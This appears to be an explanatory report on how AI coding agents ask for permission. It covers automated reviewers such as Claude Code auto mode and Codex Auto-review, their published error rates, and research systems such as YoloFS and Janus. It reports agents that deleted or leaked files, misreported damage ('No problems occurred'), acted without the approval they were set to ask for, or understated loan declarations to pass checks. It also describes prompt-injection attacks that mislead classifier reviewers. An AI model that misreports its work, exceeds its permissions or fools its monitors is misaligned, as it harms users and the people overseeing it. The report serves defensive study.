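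OpenAI's closest equivalent is an illustrative snapshot of its own use, published in April 2026. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted prompts and OpenAI counted all actions.

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. For comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This shows that people read some dialogs, but a higher rejection rate is to be expected for plans, because a developer can dislike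 a plan without thinking it dangerous.

The settings files are better evidence that people want the approval prompts to stop. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, where no one reviews anything.

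Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research firm, who knew only that they were in a coding study. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier research on habituation.

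The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers at work may do better than 13.6%. Those conditions don't explain the fall over a session as easily. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

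### A model as the broker

An automated reviewer does a portal's job of deciding what a sandboxed program may have, but a model answers where the portal would have asked the user. In Claude Code, each action passes through these steps until one settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's allow, ask and deny rules.
2. It approves read-only actions and edits in the working directory, except edits to sensitive files such as `.npmrc` or anything in `.git`.
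3. The classifier judges the rest, mainly shell commands and network access.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way or asks the user.

As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess what a command would do, taking into account the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised that effect. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on the server.

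The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the output because hostile text usually enters there. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

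This means that when the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a real search or the agent made it up. The protection is also incomplete because `CLAUDE.md` may be in the repository. A contributor who slips an instruction into it, as in Zed's example of the stolen key, could influence both the agent and its reviewer.

Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, receives more context. According to documentation from May 2026, it sees the agent's visible messages and relevant command output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. It therefore has a better chance of finding out what a script does, but an attacker also has more text to mislead it with. OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving commands.

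Auto-review rates each request by risk. It can approve low- and medium-risk requests, requires clear authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. If a review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

After a refusal in either tool, the agent may stop and ask the user. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Before that, a Codex user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

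Claude Code's users can also overrule the classifier in conversation, but they have to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the message has to name the branch. A prohibition such as "don't push" also works, but the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when a long conversation is shortened to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must hold. A portal's permission store may be hard to inspect, but the answers saved there don't depend on a conversation history.

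### How the reviewers err

The companies have published these error rates:

| Published | What the reviewer judged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked | Allowed 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowed 5.7% |
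| OpenAI, April 2026 | Requests that its employees had approved | Denied 0.9% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented cases of an overeager agent | Allowed 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented attacks through hostile text | Allowed 0.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Allowed 11% |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because the 52 actions behind it came from real sessions. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The March results are also for an older model than the one Claude Code now uses by default.

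OpenAI's 0.7% covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the figure to 9.8%, although OpenAI considers many of those misses not very serious.

Outside testers have attacked both products. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 times on each model to hijack the agent through hostile text, using versions from July 2026. None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review.

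That comparison reflects differences between the models more than between the reviewers. In `bypassPermissions`, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks on Claude models succeeded, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. Codex's rate without a sandbox or reviewer was 19.03%, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had already released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

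The case for an automated reviewer is strongest where the alternative is no review, as in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started with all checks off. A reviewer also leaves users with few enough questions that they can read each one. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and the user had to deal with the other three. But users never hear about the requests that the reviewer wrongly approves, so having fewer questions to read doesn't help them catch those errors.

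A developer also can't predict a reviewer's decisions the way they can predict a file permission, because they can't be sure how a model will apply a rule to a particular command. The rules themselves are available: Anthropic prints its full list on request, and OpenAI's policy is public and open to change. But when Claude Code's classifier blocks something, it usually gives only the name of the rule it matched. OpenAI does not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees, and adds that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't look.

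### Twenty-one research systems and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) reviews 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. Franziska Roesner also worked on the access control gadgets described earlier. Of the 21 proposals, eight had passed peer review, twelve were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper. The researchers started with 30 and dropped nine that covered only language models without tools, applied one policy to all users or described no concrete system.

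They sorted the systems by how users state a policy, what form the system stores it in, how the system translates the policy into that form, and how it detects violations. A system can use several approaches at once.

| Part of the system | Approaches, with the number of research systems |
|---|---|
| What the user provides | No policy (5), ordinary language (6), security labels (3), a choice from fixed options (5), structured rules (2), any code (1) |
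| What the system keeps | No policy (1), ordinary language (1), security labels (4), fixed options (4), structured rules (10), any code (1) |
| How it gets there | No conversion (1), a model predicts the policy (7), a model translates the user's words (4), a fixed procedure translates them (2), the user's policy applies exactly as given (9) |
| What catches violations | Nothing beyond the agent's cooperation (1), the makers of outside tools (1), a model's judgement (3), code a model writes for each task (3), code a model writes once from the policy (1), ordinary software (12), the user (3) |

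A security label marks data as private or public, for example, so that software can stop private data from reaching a public destination.

Michael and Roesner found three aims in this research. Twelve systems try to reduce users' work, eleven give their policies a formal basis, and twelve enforce policies predictably, without leaving the decision to a model. No system does all three. Five combine little work for the user with predictable enforcement, the combination a tired developer needs most.

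Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Six proposals don't state what they are meant to protect against. Most of the others assume a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or is misled by hostile text, and only one addresses the possibility that users might want protection from the company that runs the agent.

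The researchers then tried five commercial products between late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's ordinary and agent modes, and Codex. They gave each one access to a test email account or a folder where the product allowed it, set it tasks under every available setting, and then tried to take the access back. They found that the products tend either to prompt the user frequently or to let a model decide, with little user control.

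Of the five, Codex made it clearest which of the two was in force. Auto-review was off unless the user turned it on, but once on, it applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's ordinary mode prompted the user for approval of every action that needed permission, and the user could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's servers, offered no permission settings.

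The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the application to withdraw a session's access to a folder once it had been granted, and reopening an old session restored that access.

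Claude Code was not among the five, so these faults are not findings about it. Michael and Roesner mention it only as another example of the two extremes, since auto mode lets a model make the decisions and `bypassPermissions` removes even that check. The description fits Claude Code's defaults better than its full range of settings. For example, a developer can make auto mode ask before every `git push`, which the Claude chatbot's three settings didn't allow. But such a rule matches only the command as written, so it again has the weakness of judging text.

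### The upgrade job in three modes

The table uses the same numbers of installations, test runs and other steps as before. It applies to an agent that reads and edits files with its own tools, commits and pushes in one command, and has no stored rules.

| Need | Questions in Claude Code, Manual, no sandbox | Questions in Codex, default sandbox | Questions in Claude Code, Auto, no sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
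| Project files | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Registry, cache and token | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sibling repository | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Container socket | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Push to GitHub | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 15 | 1 |

Switching from Manual mode to `acceptEdits` removes the 60 approval prompts for edits and leaves 20. Clicking "don't ask again" at the first test run removes nine more, but the rule stays with the project and covers every later version of every library.

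Codex asks for approval 15 times, as Zed does for its sandbox. But an approved installation that runs outside the Codex sandbox has all the developer's permissions, while Zed grants access to one host and one folder. The developer could avoid those four requests by making the package cache writable in advance and allowing only the registry's address. The tests could then read the token and reach the registry, as they can in Zed after the developer approves access for the whole conversation.

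Codex's cloud version handles the token better. It installs packages in a setup phase that has network access and secrets, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. This works when a project's packages are known beforehand, but the upgrade needs a new package after the agent has started.

In auto mode, the developer sees only one prompt, when the agent first reads the sibling repository. Choosing the lasting "yes" allows reads anywhere outside the project, including the token file. Adding that one repository to the session at the start avoids both the prompt and the broad permission. The push raises no prompt because the classifier's default rules allow pushing to the repository the agent is working in. The developer therefore has to approve the safest of the outside needs but sees no prompt for the push or the container socket, the two that Felt and colleagues' scheme would have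 required the developer to confirm.

The classifier reviews the ten test runs based on the `npm test` command and the user's request to get the tests passing. The library's code came from the registry, so the classifier never reads it. A developer shown the same prompt would have no more information. Here, auto mode avoids ten interruptions but doesn't make the container any safer.

Turning on the sandbox too adds protection for the token, as much as separate approvals give it in Zed, because each installation can then name the registry as its only host and the access ends with that command. Tests that use the container socket would still have to run outside the sandbox, unless the developer runs the database inside it, as in Zed.

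## Two experiments in asking the user less

Claude Code and Codex ask the user fewer questions by letting a second model answer some of them. Two research systems from 2026 take other approaches. YoloFS lets an agent change files without asking, but keeps the changes away from the real files until the user has reviewed them. Janus is a test bed for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions.

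### What goes wrong when agents handle files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. These reports were the starting point for YoloFS, which is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent with all approvals turned off.

Of the 290 reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of these, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project in 42%. Among the cases with information on whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

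Approval prompts often failed to help. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Agents also missed the effects of their commands, and one reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Most of this damage was changes and deletions, which a copy of the old files would have repaired. But people notice a missing folder sooner than a stolen key, so public reports probably understate the number of leaks. The collection also covers only damage to files, not to databases or online services.

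### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the existing one. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root directory, so they have no path to the real files that avoids it. Suppose one command edits `package.json`, deletes `old.js` and renames a folder:

1. When the command opens `package.json` for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the writes to the copy.
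2. When the command deletes `old.js`, YoloFS marks that path as absent and leaves the original where it is.
3. When the command renames the folder, YoloFS records that the new name leads to the old folder. It doesn't copy the contents.
4. YoloFS adds each change to a journal.
5. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or decide later.

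Zhong and colleagues call this staging. Inside YoloFS, the agent sees its own changes as if they were real, so it can edit a file and then run the tests on it. Only the user can commit the changes, because the kernel refuses commit requests from processes that have YoloFS as their root.

Staging would help with a weakness in Zed, where a language server may run a newly written Rust macro before the developer has read it. Staging would help because a language server outside YoloFS would still read the old files. However, the developer's editor would also show the old files. If the developer changed one of them during the session, a later commit could overwrite that change, since YoloFS leaves conflicts between sessions to other tools.

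YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by placing a marker in the journal. If a later command writes to a file that was already in the store, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the earlier one. The agent gets a summary of how the last command changed the files and can return to any snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake, and the user can see what went wrong.

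YoloFS avoids most of the slowdown that led Zed to remove its checkpoints. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it was as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files at the end took another 3.5 seconds.

Flatpak's document portal doesn't stage changes, although it is well placed to do so because it already handles every operation on a shared file. It passes each write straight to the original, which is why the Okular user who deleted files from the portal's folder lost the originals. With staging, the deletions would have waited for review. The trash portal comes closest, since a user can restore a file from the trash, but it covers only deletions, and only when an application calls it.

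### What a permission question covers

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS has to decide on some accesses before they happen. Each path has one of five policies:

- `allow` permits reading, writing and running files.
- `read-only` permits reading and running them, but not writing.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running them, and asks before a write.
- `ask` asks before any of these.
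- `deny` blocks everything.

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific path has its own policy. By default, the agent can work in the project without permission, but YoloFS asks the user before a command accesses the rest of the home directory. Listing file names doesn't need permission.

As with Ubuntu's prompts, the kernel holds the program's call while the user decides. The prompt shows the path, the operation and the name of the process. The user can answer for that one access or save a rule that applies to the path whichever command uses it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access, so an agent working overnight gets an error instead of waiting until morning.

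Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission because the user doesn't have to write a complete policy in advance. In the sandboxes that Zed and Claude Code build with bubblewrap, a command that needs another folder has to restart under wider rules. But in YoloFS, a new rule takes effect at the next access, while the command is still running. The user can also withdraw a rule mid-job.

The path is much more informative than the command. `cargo build` looks harmless on its own, but a developer who sees that it is trying to read an SSH key has good reason to refuse. The process name is less reliable, since a Linux program can change it.

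Saved rules go into a configuration file for the project and apply in later sessions. This has the same drawback as the file chooser's permanent grants, because a folder the agent needed for one upgrade stays accessible during the next job. The file at least lists all the rules in one place.

### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

The first experiment tested whether an agent would notice unexpected damage. The researchers wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects the agent could read the script beforehand, while in others a compiled program caused the damage.

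The experiment tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in both cases. It also tested OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Google's Gemini command-line agent without YoloFS.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage in 8 of the 11 projects and went back to the previous snapshot, though nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In the formatter case, it saw that two documents had disappeared, restored them and only then read the script.

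Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask in one. Gemini let it happen in nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user in all 11, because each command had failed in its sandbox. It asked whether to run the command outside the sandbox, which gave the user no hint of the damage.

The three failures with YoloFS are the most useful part of the result. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere, then deleted the original, and Claude Code took this for normal deployment. Claude Code also accepted an installer that reset the project's settings and a repair tool that overwrote them. In each case the agent had a list of the changes and found a plausible reason for them. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but only if they knew better than the agent what the command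 should have done.

Eleven projects are too few to establish how often agents correct themselves, and none had more than 41 lines of code. An unexpected deletion is easy to spot in a summary of three files, but much harder to spot after an installation that has changed thousands. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may notice more. Finally, the damage came from commands, while the agent was trying to do its job properly. An agent misled by hostile text may see the same summary and carry on.

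### Questions in 112 routine tasks

In the second experiment, the agents did 112 tasks, each a single file operation such as reading, copying or deleting. Some file paths stayed in the project, some led outside it and some passed through a symbolic link.

A program answered the agents' questions, always allowing the action and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded and the average number of questions per task.

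| Agent | Success | Questions in the project | Questions outside it | Questions with links | Questions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions Claude Code asked, mainly by allowing all work in the project. It asked no fewer questions than Codex, which also allows such work. Its advantage over Codex is in the content of the questions. To replace one word in a file, Codex asked the user to approve a multi-line shell script and offered never to ask again about `sed -i`, which would have allowed any `sed -i` edit. YoloFS would have asked about the file.

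The interaction count excludes the user's review of the changes at the end. With a review after every task, YoloFS would take 1.4 interactions per task, more than Claude Code without it. One review can cover a long session, so YoloFS should compare better on real jobs, but the experiment didn't include any.

It also didn't include people. The results show how many questions the design produces, but not whether users answer them sensibly or read the list of changes before they commit. Developers can already review their changes in Git, and many only skim them. If users learn to type the commit command without reading the list, they will have consent fatigue at the end of the work instead of the beginning.

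### Six assistants and three simulated users

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) deals with permissions more generally. In its example, an agent that manages someone's email receives a message asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and only the user can tell which. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the mailbox doesn't contain the necessary information.

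Janus has two parts. Janus-Core is an agent that can work with different permission assistants, the components that manage the user's part in its decisions. Janus-Harness tests these assistants automatically. The researchers first identified the main design choices in how to involve users, then built six assistants that combine those choices differently. They tested the assistants in three scenarios with three synthetic responders standing in for the user.

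One of the six turns a user's decision about a single case into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a later study by another group, points out that, as the simulation showed, a rule that suits one case may not fit the next. A coding agent's stored rule for `npm test` has the same weakness.

Brigham and colleagues judged the assistants on privacy, security, and the burden they place on the user. User input could improve privacy and security significantly, and help from a model could make the user's decisions less demanding. No assistant was best in every situation. They also concluded that designers have to allow for tired users, since a design that relies on careful answers won't protect users who stop paying attention.

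No real users took part. Simulating users is far cheaper than a laboratory study and can show what happens to a design if people behave in a certain way, such as approving everything, but it can't show how many people behave that way. The finding about easier decisions needs particular caution, because a program doesn't get tired or confused.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that offers users permissions with limits instead of only Allow, Deny and Always Allow. Its 16 participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary prompts. The group was small and recruited partly through university mailing lists, but the result suggests that people will choose a narrower permission if the dialog offers one, which Zed's prompts don't.

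In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict them. Two of the Janus researchers also worked on this study. Such predictions could spare users some questions, but a model that learns how people usually decide will also learn the mistakes they commonly make.

The closest support for YoloFS comes from interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). When deciding about permissions, practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, how much time they had, and how tired they were. The study recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions, which staging does for changes to files.

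### Reads, network sends and pushes

Reviewing changes afterward works only while nothing has left the computer. If the agent reads a token, restoring an earlier snapshot brings back the files but doesn't remove the token from the model's context. If the model runs on a company's servers, the token has also left the machine. The developer can revoke the token and create a new one, but can't undo anything someone did with the old one before then. YoloFS is therefore right to ask before the agent reads files that contain credentials.

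It has no similar control over the network. A program allowed to read a file can send it anywhere, and the journal won't record that. A harness would need a separate mechanism to control network access, such as Zed's proxy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same principles could apply to other systems, including databases and cloud services: showing what the agent did, making its actions reversible where possible, and asking before those that aren't.

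However, a harness could hold back some network actions, such as an email or a push, until the developer has reviewed them. It can't hold back a package download, because the job can't continue without the package.

Holding an action back helps only if the reviewer sees the action itself. In tests of an unrelated system also called *Janus* (2026), a model approved loans, and the system's checks relied on what the model declared about each one. The checks blocked every loan that the model declared to be over the limit, but four loans in one round of tests and three in another were paid out because the declaration understated the request. For a push, the developer should therefore see the actual commits and the server's address, with the agent's summary only as an explanation.

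A push is partly reversible. The developer can delete the branch from GitHub, but by then colleagues may have fetched it, and the server may have started automatic tests or a deployment. During a push from inside YoloFS, Git would write the new commit to the staged copy of the repository, then send it to the real server. If the developer later discarded the session, the commit would disappear from their computer but the branch would remain on GitHub.

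YoloFS might not show a prompt for the push. Git can log in with a key from `~/.ssh`, in which case the developer would see a prompt about reading that key. If the SSH agent holds the key, Git doesn't need to read the file, and the push goes through without a prompt.

### The sample task, divided by what the developer can undo

The upgrade job combines both kinds of access, sometimes within one need:

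| Need | What the developer can undo | What the developer cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | All changes, until the commit | The reading of any secrets among them |
| Package registry | The installation of the downloaded files | The sending of data along with a request |
| Package cache | All changes, until the commit | Nothing of importance |
| File with the token | Changes to the file | The reading of the token |
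| Sibling repository | Changes, if the agent makes any | The reading of its code |
| Container socket | Little or nothing | Whatever the daemon does with root rights |
| Push to GitHub | The branch, by deleting it | The copies that others have fetched |

With YoloFS, the 120 operations on project files trigger no prompts. The package cache, the token and the sibling repository are elsewhere in the home directory, so each triggers at least one. Three saved rules would cover them: `allow` for `~/.npm`, `read-only` for the token file and `read-only` for the sibling repository. The developer should set the repository rule on the whole folder, because a rule for a single file doesn't cover other files in the folder.

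The rule for the token is the weak one, because the new library could read the file too. One-time answers are hardly better, because npm reads its configuration whenever it starts, so the four installations and ten test runs would raise at least 14 questions about the same file. By the tenth, few developers would consider whether npm or the library was asking. A broker that adds the token to registry requests would avoid these questions, since the file could then stay closed to everything in the sandbox.

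In the review at the end, the developer wants to see about 60 changed project files, but the installations may have added thousands more to the project's packages and the cache. If all of them appear in one list, a changed startup script is easy to miss. A harness could show the project's own files in full, summarise the installed packages by name and version, and put any change outside the expected folders at the top. It could also use a temporary cache and delete it after the job, so that nobody has to review it.

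The same review can cover the push. Nothing in the job depends on the push, so the harness can hold it until the developer has looked at the changes, then commit the files and send the branch. The developer would choose the two folders at the start and make one decision at the end about work they can inspect. In the earlier count, Codex asked 15 questions during this job, each before there was a result to inspect.

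The container socket remains the exception. The daemon runs outside YoloFS, so its changes to the host aren't staged. Those changes also can't wait for the review, because the tests need the database while they run. If the container mounts the project folder, it will get the old files, because the daemon can't access the staged ones. Running the database as an ordinary program inside the sandbox, as in the solution for Zed, avoids these problems. The database's files would then be staged like any others, and the developer could discard them after the tests.
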